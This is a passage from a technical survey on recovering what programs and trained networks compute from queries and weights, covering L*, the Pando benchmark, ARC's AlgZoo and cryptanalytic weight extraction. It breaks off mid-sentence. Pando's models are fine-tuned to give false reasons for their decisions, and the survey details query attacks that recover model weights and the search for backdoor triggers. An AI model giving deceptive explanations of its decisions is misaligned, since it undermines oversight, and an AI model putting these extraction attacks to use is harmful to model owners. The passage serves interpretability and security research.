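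The method runs the original program again while holding down one key after another. When a key produces movement, the method writes a program with that key as a condition and checks it against the original, both with and without the key held down. It recovered all 16 programs of this kind. An empty program would also pass the check without the key, so only the check with the key gives evidence for the condition. The published procedure stops at the first key that produces movement, so it could miss a second key or a combination of keys.

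Such behaviour is common. Si and Zhang examined 262 real Scratch projects and found that 31% had visible behaviour that depends on input.

They also list differences that no video can reveal:

- a variable that never affects the screen
- code that never runs or has no visible effect
- the order of independent statements
- the order of independent scripts
- data that the program stores elsewhere without displaying it

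If output means only what appears on screen, programs that differ only in these ways compute the same function, so a method loses nothing by returning the simplest one.

Matching a program's video is weaker evidence of equivalence than a proof. On 798 generated programs, the method matched the original frame by frame in 794 cases, but a separate checker with access to the source code could prove equivalence in only 635 of those. Most of the generated programs also used only movements in the method's small vocabulary. The method recovered four of the 29 real projects that produced a result.

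### Programs as explanations of a language model

The same approach can explain a language model's behaviour without looking inside it. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang look for short Python programs that give the same answers as a model on a particular task. They first trained an agent to recover known programs by choosing its own inputs over at most five turns. On 11 new programs, the average share of correct outputs rose from 0.28 before training to 0.61 after. Both averages use the best turn for each program, so they are somewhat inflated.

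One of the harder programs turned scores into letter grades. The recovered programs tended to have the right structure but the wrong thresholds, such as an A starting at 90 instead of 93. A few queries between 90 and 93 would have corrected this, but random scores would rarely land there.

Tey and Jiang then gave a program-writing model examples of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked to choose its favourite of two numbers, Gemini picked the second one 72% of the time, so the recovered program just returns the second number. In another task, Gemini had to recommend whether to buy a house, given its cost, size and distance from a school. The recovered program returns yes if the house costs less than $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from the school, and it matched Gemini's answer on 87% of new cases. Tey and Jiang don't report how often a program that always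 returns no would have matched. If Gemini rejected most of the houses, the three conditions may add very little accuracy.

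## What happens when the target is a trained network?

Tey and Jiang graded their house-buying program against Gemini's own answers, since there was nothing else to grade it against. When researchers train a network on the outputs of a known program, they should also grade explanations against the network's own outputs. This is easier to forget in that case, because the program that labelled the training data can be mistaken for a correct description of what the network computes.

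### The network's own output is the answer

Suppose someone trains a network on the three-bit example, (x1 XOR x2) AND x3, but stops too early, so the network returns 1 on 111 instead of 0. The network then computes (x1 OR x2) AND x3. A method that returns Program A is wrong about this network, even though Program A matches the training data.

Comparing a description with the labels doesn't show how well it matches the network. If the network disagrees with the labels on a share a of inputs, and the description disagrees with the labels on a share b, then:

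```
|a - b|  <=  disagreement between description and network  <=  a + b
```

A network that is 95% right and a description that is 97% right can disagree on anywhere from 2% to 8% of inputs. A description that matches every label disagrees with this network on exactly the 5% of inputs that the network gets wrong. Someone auditing the network probably wants to know about those mistakes.

The labels still measure how well the network learned its task. That is a separate result, and a benchmark should report it separately.

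### Pando: planted rules in a language model

*Pando*, released in April 2026, tests recovery on language models with planted rules. Its main experiments use 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to follow a randomly drawn decision tree. (The full collection has more than 1,000 models, including those for extra checks.)

Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. In one scenario, the fields describe a car, and the model outputs whether to buy it. The others concern choosing a film and spotting policy violations. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields, with d between 1 and 4. A depth-1 tree might be "buy if the car is used".

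The models also differ in whether and how they learned to explain their decisions. A third trained only on the answers "yes" and "no". Another third also learned to give the true reason, and the rest learned to give a false reason, based on a second tree that shares no fields with the first. This matters because a white-box tool might appear to work on a model that explains its rule when asked, even though asking would have done as well.

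An agent receives ten random inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 writes a rule based on them, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The baseline agent gets nothing else, while each of the other agents also gets one extra source of information about the same ten inputs:

- *Gradients* measure how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each field.
- *RelP* (relevance patching) is a variant that uses modified rules to pass scores backward through the layers.
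- The *logit lens* treats each layer as if it were the last and lists the words it would predict.
- *Token similarity* lists the words whose representations most resemble the model's activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into features, each with a short description of what it seems to respond to.
- *Circuit tracing* draws a graph of how such features influence one another and the answer.
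- *Prefilling* starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue. This needs no access to its internals.

Two other black-box methods use no language model. Tree voting draws 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. Nearest neighbour copies the answer of the most similar example.

These are the average results, in percent. The last column scores the fields named in the agent's rule with F1, which combines how many of the named fields are right with how many of the right fields are named:

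| Method | Accuracy: no reasons | Accuracy: true reasons | Accuracy: false reasons | Field F1: no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
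| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Baseline: examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any white-box tool when they had learned to give true reasons, but slightly worse than the baseline when they had learned to give false ones. RelP beat the baseline by about 4 to 6 points in every condition, and plain gradients beat it by almost 3. No other white-box tool beat it by more than half a point in any condition.

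Tree voting makes these gains look less impressive. It uses only the ten examples, and its one advantage is assuming that the rule is a decision tree, yet it comes within 0.2 points of RelP on the models with false reasons. So GPT-5.1 did not use the examples as well as it could have, and a better black-box method could close much of the gap. RelP is still clearly better at naming the right fields, so it seems to provide information that the examples don't.

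Ten examples can't fully determine the deeper trees, because a depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, each with its own answer, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. On these trees, RelP scored 60.8%, nearest neighbour 59.0% and the baseline 57.2%. On the models without true reasons, RelP's lead over the baseline was about 10 points when the agents received only three examples, and it shrank as they received more.

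*Pando* also gives a bound on how much a tool can add:

```
gain in best possible accuracy  <=  sqrt( I / 2 )
```

Here I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output gives about the model's answer on a new input, beyond what the examples, any stated reason and the input give. If the examples covered the whole domain, I would be zero, and white-box access couldn't improve predictions. The bound applies to the best possible predictor, so a tool can improve GPT-5.1's predictions by more than the bound if it draws attention to something already in the examples.

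### Why did gradients help?

To find out what the tools measured, the researchers analysed the tools' scores for the two-valued fields in 80 car models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient scores, but at most 2.3% for the other tools analysed. Field identity alone explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. *Pando* concludes that gradients track how the model decides, whereas the other readings mostly reflect how it represents the task.

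A simpler explanation may be that a gradient with respect to the input measures how the output responds to changes in the input, which is very close to what the agent has to predict. A black-box agent could get similar information by changing one field at a time, using ten extra queries per example. The benchmark doesn't allow this because every agent gets the same random inputs, so it is unclear how many queries would provide as much information as a gradient.

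The sparse autoencoders may also have been at a disadvantage because their features came from Gemma before fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't help the autoencoders. An automated search didn't find a much better method either. Claude Code, a coding agent, tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and raised accuracy on the car models from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, a gain within the margin of error.

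### Which scores use the model, and which use the tree?

The ten example answers and the 90 test answers all come from the fine-tuned model, so *accuracy* follows the rule that the network's own output is the correct answer. But *Pando* describes the test inputs as ones where the model "forms correct decisions". If this means that the researchers removed inputs on which the model disagreed with its tree, then the two give the same answers throughout the test, and a method couldn't gain accuracy by describing the model's mistakes.

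This would have little effect on most of the results, because every model had to agree with its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 validation inputs. But at depth 1, all the methods that used a language model scored between 92% and 97%, close enough for a few mistakes by the target model to matter.

The answer key for *field F1* is less clear. According to the paper, a field counts as relevant if changing it at random alters the model's output more than 1% of the time, over 10,000 trials. But the code repository for *Pando* stores these sensitivities by planted rule, not by model, which suggests that they come from the tree. (Measuring them on all 720 models would take 72 million runs.)

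The two keys could differ. A model that is wrong on 4% of inputs might be wrong mostly about one brand of car, even though its tree ignores brand. A method that reports brand would then be right about the model but lose points under a key based on the tree. The analysis of what the tools measure has the same limitation, because it classifies fields by whether they are in the planted rule.

None of these scores tests how the model computes its output, because the fields that can change the output depend only on the input-output function. *Pando* explicitly does not claim that the models store their rules as decision trees.

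### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Pando's agents cannot choose their inputs. For networks that read strings, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm *L\** chooses its own queries and can recover the function exactly. It uses two kinds of query to find the smallest finite automaton for the function, which is unique by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A *membership query* returns the output on one string. An *equivalence query* checks a proposed automaton and returns either "correct" or a *counterexample*, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

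Suppose someone trains a network to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, using all 15 strings of up to three bits. The network gets them all right, but it has only learned to count to three, so after the third 1 its output stays at 1 whatever bits follow.

L* starts with the empty string and the strings one bit longer. The output is 0 for the empty string and for 0, but 1 for the string 1, so L* needs a second state. It then extends the string 1 by one bit:

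| String | Output | Treated as the same state as |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 0 | 0 | empty |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | empty |

After five membership queries, L* proposes the usual two-state parity automaton. This automaton implements the rule that labelled the training data, but it doesn't match the network. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 1111, on which the automaton outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

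L* now adds the strings 11, 111 and 1111 to its table. The automaton had treated 1 and 111 as the same state, but adding another 1 gives output 0 in one case and 1 in the other. So L* adds a column for "followed by 1", which separates them. The empty string and 11 still look alike, but adding a 1 to them gives 1 and 111, which are now different states. L* therefore adds a column for "followed by 11" as well:

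| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | Followed by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are four different rows, so the new automaton has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more 1s. The automaton describes the network exactly, including its failure to count past three.

Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries to learn an automaton with n states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample. Without equivalence queries this guarantee no longer holds, because the network might differ from the learned automaton on one long, untested string.

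### From L* to recurrent networks

For a trained network, nobody can answer an equivalence query with certainty. One option, which Angluin described, is to replace it with random tests. To end up with an error rate above e at most a share d of the time, the i-th equivalence query needs about this many tests:

```
( ln(1/d) + i * ln 2 ) / e
```

The number of tests rises with i because each query uses up part of the allowed risk d, with half going to the first query, a quarter to the second, and so on. For e = 1% and d = 5%, the first query needs 369 tests and the third needs 508. As with any random test, the result holds only for the distribution from which the test strings were drawn.

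In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found a better way to search for counterexamples in recurrent networks. They answered membership queries by running the network, but used its internal state to approximate equivalence queries. This state is a list of real numbers, so they divided the space of possible states into a finite number of regions. This gave them a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L*.

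When the two automata disagreed about a string, the method ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, the method split a region and continued the search until the two automata agreed or time ran out.

This search could find mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on its training or test data, but the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network's output confirmed the mistake, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the regions accurately describe how the network works.

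Even if the two automata agree, they may not be equivalent to the network, since both can be wrong about the same string. Some networks may also have no equivalent finite automaton. An automaton would need infinitely many states to match a network that can count brackets to any depth, so extraction produces automata that work only up to some depth.

In 2019, Weiss and colleagues adapted the approach to networks that output probabilities, using automata with weighted transitions. In 2022, Edi Muškardin and colleagues returned to purely black-box testing, using test strings designed to check each state of the proposed automaton. They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted. White-box access can help find counterexamples, but well-chosen queries can sometimes do better.

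### Tiny networks that nobody can fully explain

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, shows that explaining a trained network completely quickly becomes difficult as the network grows, even with white-box access. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Unlike the networks in InterpBench, they could learn any mechanism that worked.

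ARC describes its attempts to understand three of the networks for this task:

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

For ARC, an explanation of a network is an estimate of the network's accuracy that comes from reasoning about its weights. ARC counts how much surprise the explanation involves, in bits. Checking that a weight is positive, for example, adds one bit, because it could as easily have been negative. Any surprise left in the actual accuracy counts too. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of optimisation, also in bits, that went into selecting its weights. The total for the smallest network is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly meets this standard.

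A separate and generally easier test is whether the estimate is at least as precise as random testing for the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, a few calculations give the error rate as precisely as tens of thousands of random tests would. For the largest of the three, the researchers have not matched random testing.

The researchers did understand part of the largest network. Two of its hidden units, here called p and q, keep track of the largest number so far. For each new number x, they update approximately like this:

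```
new p = max(0, p + q)
new q = max(0, x - p - q)
```

On the list 3, 5, 2, this gives:

| Number read | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Other units build on this pair, and some compute the largest number after leaving out one entry. But most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections to the others, and nobody has worked out what they do. The small errors in the approximations also add up.

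The researchers used what they had learned to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of lists and the handmade one on about 1%, so the two must disagree on at least about 3.7% of lists. The handmade network's higher accuracy therefore makes it a worse description of the trained network.

One might reasonably call a network understood before it meets ARC's standard. Even so, 432 parameters is very few, and the researchers had complete access to them.

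### When queries reveal the weights

Under some conditions, black-box queries are enough to recover a network's weights. The simplest case is a network with a single ReLU unit, a unit that outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. Suppose that the hidden function is:

```
f(x1, x2) = 2 * max(0, x1 - 2*x2 - 1)
```

The output is 0 until the weighted sum becomes positive, then rises in a straight line. The point where the slope changes is a *kink*. With x2 held at 0, four queries are enough to find it. The output is 0 at x1 = −1 and x1 = 0, 4 at x1 = 3, and 6 at x1 = 4. The line through the last two points reaches 0 at x1 = 1, so there is a kink at (1, 0).

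The next step is to measure how sharply the output bends there in different directions. For a direction D and a step size e, the *second difference* at a point X is:

```
( f(X + e*D) + f(X - e*D) - 2*f(X) ) / e
```

At a kink, this equals the unit's outgoing weight times the size of the change in its weighted sum along D. With e = 1, the results at (1, 0) are:

| Direction | Outputs on the two sides | Second difference |
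|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | f(2, 0) = 2, f(0, 0) = 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | f(1, 1) = 0, f(1, −1) = 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | f(2, 1) = 0, f(0, −1) = 2 | 2 |

The first two rows show that the weight on x2 is twice the size of the weight on x1. If the weights had the same sign, the third result would be 2 + 4 = 6, but it is 2, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. The weighted sum must be 0 at the kink, which gives a bias of −1 on the same scale. The output is 0 to the left of the kink, so the unit switches on as x1 increases.

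In a larger network each unit creates its own kinks, and e must be small enough to avoid crossing a second one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this extends to many layers. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its effect, "peel" it off and treat the second layer as the first.

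### What remains undetermined

The queries cannot determine the scale of a ReLU unit's weights. If we double everything inside the max and halve the number outside it, the function stays the same:

```
2 * max(0, x1 - 2*x2 - 1)  =  1 * max(0, 2*x1 - 4*x2 - 2)
```

The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. A unit that is never active has no effect on the output, and two identical units can split their outgoing weight in any proportion without changing the output.

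Attacks need a separate step to recover the overall sign of a unit's weights. Since max(0, z) equals z + max(0, −z), reversing the sign changes the function only by z, which has no kink, so second differences can't detect the change. The flat side of the one-unit network made its sign obvious, but in a larger network other units usually hide the flat side.

In practice, the precision of the network's outputs limits this test. If each output has a rounding error of up to r, the second difference can be off by as much as 4r/e. With a step of 0.001, outputs rounded to six decimal places give an error of at most 0.002. With three decimal places the error can reach 2, which is as large as two of the results in the table above.

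### How large a network can queries recover?

Instead of measuring kinks, one can train a second network, the *student*, to imitate the first. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits, using students with four times as many hidden units as the original. In theory, if such a student computes exactly the same function, each of its units either copies a unit of the original or does nothing useful. Grouping the copies then gives the original weights.

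Earlier work had succeeded with up to 256 hidden units. With 512 hidden units and about 407,000 parameters, a student network trained on the original network's outputs for 60,000 digit images matched those outputs closely, with an average squared error of about 0.0001. But its weights were mostly wrong, and its error on pictures of clothing was around 5.

Rotating or flipping the images didn't solve the problem, and neither did adding random noise. Beiser and colleagues suggest that noise centered on zero mostly cancels out in a unit's weighted sum of 784 pixels. They instead added noise that was all positive for some images and all negative for others. With 180,000 of these queries, they recovered the weights of all 512 units almost perfectly. They also recovered a network of this size starting from only 5,000 images, by combining the noise with new images, each made from a grid of nine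 others.

Methods that use these students assume a network with one hidden layer, and most attacks based on kinks assume that the attacker knows the whole architecture. Shen and colleagues removed much of this assumption in 2026. Their method recovers the number of layers, the width of each layer and the weights of fully connected ReLU networks whose exact outputs are visible. It guesses a layer's width, starting at 1, and checks the guess against the weights recovered for the next layer. If the guess is too high by two, the next layer's recovered weight vectors end in two zeros, because the two extra units don't exist. Shen and colleagues report practical attacks on a wide range of such networks, and believe these are the first on deep networks of unknown architecture.

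Other attacks need only the network's final choice of class. The boundary between two classes is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on, so it also contains information about the weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, tested this on a network with four hidden layers of 64 units each:

| Layer | Units recovered, up to sign | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
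|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 64 | 21 million | 5 × 10^-14 |
| 2 | all 64 | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10^-13 |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 1 × 10^-11 |

Each query returns only a class label, so this precision has to come entirely from choosing the inputs very finely. Chen and colleagues also tested a larger network, with 3,072 inputs and 256 units in each of its first three layers, and recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 units in the second. However, they used white-box gradients to find the points where the boundary bends, so the attack was not fully black-box.

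### Why equal functions can still hide different mechanisms

It may seem that these attacks contradict the claim that outputs cannot reveal a mechanism. But they rely on an assumption about what is inside the box. This short program computes the same function as the one-unit network for all real inputs:

```
if x1 > 2*x2 + 1:
    return 2*x1 - 4*x2 - 2
else:
    return 0
```

An attack on this program would return the weights of a ReLU unit, although the program has no such unit. The result would correctly describe the function in the form of a network. If the attacker already knows that the system is a ReLU network, far fewer implementations are possible, and the weights are often close to a canonical form.

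A network's input-output function does not always determine its weights, even up to rescaling and reordering the units. The networks f and g that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize DeepLIFT have the same layout and compute the same function, so no query can distinguish them. In f, the unit max(0, x1) has a kink at x1 = 0, but the final unit is off there, so the kink does not appear in the output. In g, the corresponding unit is max(0, x1 - 1), with its kink at x1 = 1. Rescaling and reordering the units cannot turn one network into the other. An attack that recovers weights from queries can succeed only if the kinks it needs appear in the output.

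The attacks also depend on real-valued inputs. An attacker who can query fractions can tell Network A from the network with two hidden units, but one who can send only bits cannot. Language model users are similarly limited to discrete inputs, because they send text and can't move a word by 0.001 to look for a kink. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did recover the last layer of some commercial language models from their outputs, up to a linear transformation, but their method doesn't extend to earlier layers.

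Finally, recovering a network's weights does not by itself explain how the network works. If an attack recovered all 432 parameters of ARC's largest network in the table, it would produce a copy of a file anyone can already download. The copy would allow experiments on the network's internals, but someone would still have to work out what the other 11 units do.

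## What does comparing one function in three forms reveal?

If a method does better on programs than on trained networks, the reason could be the form of the targets or the functions they compute. To tell these apart, researchers can test the method on the same function as a table, a program and a trained network.

### The test on three bits

For the three-bit example, (x1 XOR x2) AND x3, the targets are the eight-row table, Program A, Program B and, say, five networks trained on the eight rows from different random seeds. The tester first runs all of them on all eight inputs. A trained network may return 0.97 instead of 1, so the tester needs a rounding rule, such as counting any output of 0.5 or more as 1. After rounding, the tester sets aside for now any network that gets a row wrong.

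The method then queries each target through the same interface, which accepts three bits and returns one. Because all the targets give the same output for any given input, a deterministic method must return the same description for each of them. The comparison is therefore an experimental version of the invariance axiom for attribution methods.

The tester also has to state which differences between descriptions don't count. If the method returns programs, they should give the same outputs on the eight rows, but one may look like Program A and another like Program B. If the method returns a canonical form, such as the Fourier coefficients, the descriptions should be identical apart from any sampling error.

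A deterministic method that uses only outputs can't fail this test. The test mainly checks whether the method and the set-up work as their designers think. A method that always returns Program A would also pass, so agreement between forms doesn't show that the answer is right.

### When the answers differ

The tester should record every query and output. If the records for two targets are identical but the descriptions differ, either the method involves randomness or it uses information besides the outputs. That information might be a function's name, its file type, or the network's longer response time.

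Running the method twice on the same target helps distinguish these explanations. Methods based on language models often vary from run to run, sometimes by design. Chan and Cotterell, for example, send the same prompt many times and tell the model to treat each answer as one draw from all the rules that fit the examples. The tester has to compare many runs of such a method. If 14 of 20 runs are right on the table and 9 of 20 on a network, chance could easily explain the gap. Where possible, fixing the method's random seed is simpler, because its random choices are then the same for every target.

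If the records themselves differ, the method may have made queries outside the shared domain. Here are two such queries to the networks from earlier sections, without rounding:

| Query | Table | Network A | Network B | Network with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | no such row | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | no such row | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Together, the two queries distinguish all three networks. A method that uses them could reasonably return a different description for each network, but it would be describing functions on a larger domain.

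Access to hidden activations can also help a method outside the range of inputs it has tested. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) tried to reconstruct a small one-input network from probes between −1 and 1, then checked the result between −3 and 3. Regression on the final outputs alone couldn't reconstruct the network. In this and two similar experiments, methods that also used hidden activations were more accurate and needed fewer probes.

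Comparing networks from several seeds makes sense only if someone checks that they compute the same function. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, tests implementation invariance by comparing feature importance scores across training runs, and describes the resulting models as functionally equivalent. But models from different training runs on real data rarely produce the same output on every possible input, even when they are equally accurate. Differences in the scores may therefore correctly reflect a difference in function. With only eight rows, one can rule out such a difference by checking each network's output on every row.

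### A network with one wrong row

The second part of the test uses a network that gets one row wrong. Training may produce one by accident, but it is easy to build one by adding a third hidden unit to the two-unit network:

```
h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 - 2)
output = h1 - 2*h2 + h3
```

The new unit is 1 on 111 and 0 on the other seven rows, so the network now returns 1 instead of 0 on 111.

Because each Fourier coefficient averages over all eight rows, changing one output from 0 to 1 changes every coefficient by exactly 1/8, up or down:

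| Set of inputs | Intended function | Network with 111 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| {1} | 0 | −1/8 |
| {2} | 0 | −1/8 |
| {3} | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| {1,2} | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 1/8 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 1/8 |
| {1,2,3} | 1/4 | 1/8 |

A method that queries all eight rows and still reports the intended function has relied on prior assumptions instead of the data. This test also catches a method that always returns Program A. But a method that never queried 111 has only guessed that row's output, so the record of queries matters here too.

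A method can also fail without any built-in assumptions about XOR. One example is the search for large Fourier coefficients, with outputs written as +1 and −1 and a threshold of 1/2. It found all four nonzero coefficients of the intended function. On the altered network, the coefficient of {3} is 3/4 and the other seven have size 1/4, so the search keeps only {3} and gives the description "the output equals x3". This is right for input 111 but wrong for 001. The tester can recognise this approximation error because the description differs from the intended function.

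The test is worth repeating with other rows. Changing row 111 makes the network compute (x1 OR x2) AND x3, a natural rule that a method might well guess. No comparably simple rule fits when row 000 is changed instead, so a method biased toward familiar rules is probably more likely to fail there.

Some methods deliberately avoid exceptions. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, present an agent that improves candidate programs step by step, using only input–output examples. To keep the agent from copying the examples into a lookup table, its instructions warn against hard-coded answers, and it scores programs like this:

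```
score = accuracy - 0.1 * complexity - 0.1 * hard-coding
```

This is sensible when the targets are ordinary programs, but it could hide a real exception. With eight examples, ignoring the wrong row lowers accuracy by 0.125, so the program with the exception scores lower only if it raises the two penalties by more than 1.25 in total. With 100 examples, ignoring the row lowers accuracy by 0.01, so the program with the exception scores lower if the penalties rise by more than 0.1.

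### How close published tests come

No published benchmark seems to give a recovery method the same function as a table, a program and a trained network. Li and colleagues have all three forms, but don't ask one method to recover the function from each. FIND, by Schwettmann and colleagues, includes ordinary code and neural modules, but not each function in all three forms. Dong and colleagues' benchmark uses only programs as targets.

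Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, come close with two forms. Their method converts a trained network into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. The tree tests which ReLU units are on, and each leaf contains the linear formula that then applies. For the original network with two hidden units, the tree would be:

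```
s = x1 + x2 + 2*x3
if s <= 2:   return 0
elif s <= 3: return s - 2
else:        return 4 - s
```

The tree and the network give the same output for every real input, including 0.5. If a deterministic method describes them differently, queries outside the domain can't explain the difference, so the method must have used something besides the outputs.

Monke and colleagues propose using such pairs to test whether feature importance methods are implementation-invariant. They also calculate importance directly from the tree and treat the result as the correct answer. LIME, SHAP and other common methods gave results that differed from this answer, especially in more complex cases. This comparison doesn't test invariance, because a method could give the same result for the tree and the network without matching Monke and colleagues' definition of importance. They acknowledge that "importance"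 has more than one meaning.

### Carrying a table over to trained networks

The clearest evidence that a result for a table can carry over to trained networks comes from a study of backdoors in image classifiers. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. For example, a small pattern in the corner of an image can make the classifier return a label chosen by an attacker. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) asked how many queries it takes to find a working trigger in a public list.

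They began with two tables, FAST and SLOW. Each row is a model the tester might face, each column is a trigger to try, and each entry is the label the model returns. Each model has the same working trigger in both tables, and each column contains each label equally often. The tables differ only in which models return which of the labels the attacker didn't choose.

With 24 possible models, 16 of them have numbers from 0 to 15. In FAST, a query can reveal one binary digit of the number, so four queries are enough. In SLOW, a query can separate at most one of eight hard cases from the rest, so the worst case takes seven. The following table gives the smallest number of queries that always suffices:

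| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either table, if the tester learns only whether the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Hwang and Seok then trained a network for every row of both tables at all three sizes, 168 classifiers in total. They tried every trigger on one fixed photograph, and all 6,048 labels matched the tables. They also checked each trigger on 9,000 other images. The intended trigger worked at least 99.97% of the time, and no other trigger reached the 90% needed to count as working.

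These two checks are enough to show that any search needs exactly the same number of queries on the table and on the networks. If every permitted query gets the same response and the same answers count as correct, the search will proceed in the same way on each. The argument would also apply to a program that returned the same labels. It doesn't apply to a tester who can use other photographs, design new triggers or read the weights, because that tester faces a different problem.

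FAST and SLOW have the same mix of labels in every column, but with 48 models one takes three times as many queries as the other. So matching the output frequencies of two benchmark tables, as one might do for random controls, doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard.

### Do two networks share a mechanism?

A method that passes the three-form test cannot show whether two of the networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses this question with white-box access. Sun and Toneva call two networks *interpretively equivalent* if the same high-level algorithm explains both, and they try to detect this without first identifying the algorithm.

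Their procedure creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. A variant should still use the same algorithm. The procedure then measures how well a linear map can convert the internal activations of one network into those of another. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants. With p as the share of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant, the score is:

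```
congruity = 1 - |2p - 1|
```

If the network's own variant always wins, p is 1 and congruity is 0. If it wins half the time, congruity is 1.

Networks A and B show why activations can carry this information. Network A's first layer has the same values, (0, 0, 1), on inputs 001 and 111. In Network B, v and w are both 0 on 001 and both 1 on 111. So no map, linear or otherwise, can calculate Network B's first layer from Network A's.

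Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this task and trained 100 networks to implement each one, using the strict interchange training used to build InterpBench. The networks had two to six layers, and their widths varied greatly. Networks that implemented the same program had high congruity. The four programs that begin by sorting the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that look for duplicates.

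These results are encouraging, but the networks may not all have computed the same function. Their accuracy was at least 96%, so two of them could disagree on up to 8% of inputs. The programs may also compute different functions. As described, the first one sorts the list and checks whether the differences between neighbours are all equal, so it would also accept a list of ten 5s. Some of the low congruity between programs could therefore reflect different outputs, although such a large gap probably has more to do with mechanism.

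They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, where earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But models in a family also share training data and much of their architecture, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The permutation networks are better evidence because their architectures varied.

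The procedure does not describe the shared algorithm. Its result also depends on which changes count as leaving the algorithm intact, so someone still has to choose how detailed the comparison should be.

### Comparing functions from weights

White-box access can also help answer the question about function. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) introduces *tensor similarity*, which uses only the weights of two networks to compare what they compute. It requires networks that multiply values together where ordinary networks use functions such as ReLU, so each output is a polynomial in the inputs.

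Different weights can give the same polynomial. For example, one network may store the product x1·x2 as a 1 in row 1, column 2 of a grid, and another as a 1 in row 2, column 1. The raw grids have a cosine similarity of 0. Tensor similarity first averages over the possible orders, so both grids have 1/2 in each of those positions and their similarity is 1. In general, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

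That guarantee concerns all real inputs, so two networks that agree on a smaller domain can still get a low score. Written with ordinary multiplication, Programs A and B become:

```
A: x1*x3 + x2*x3 - 2*x1*x2*x3
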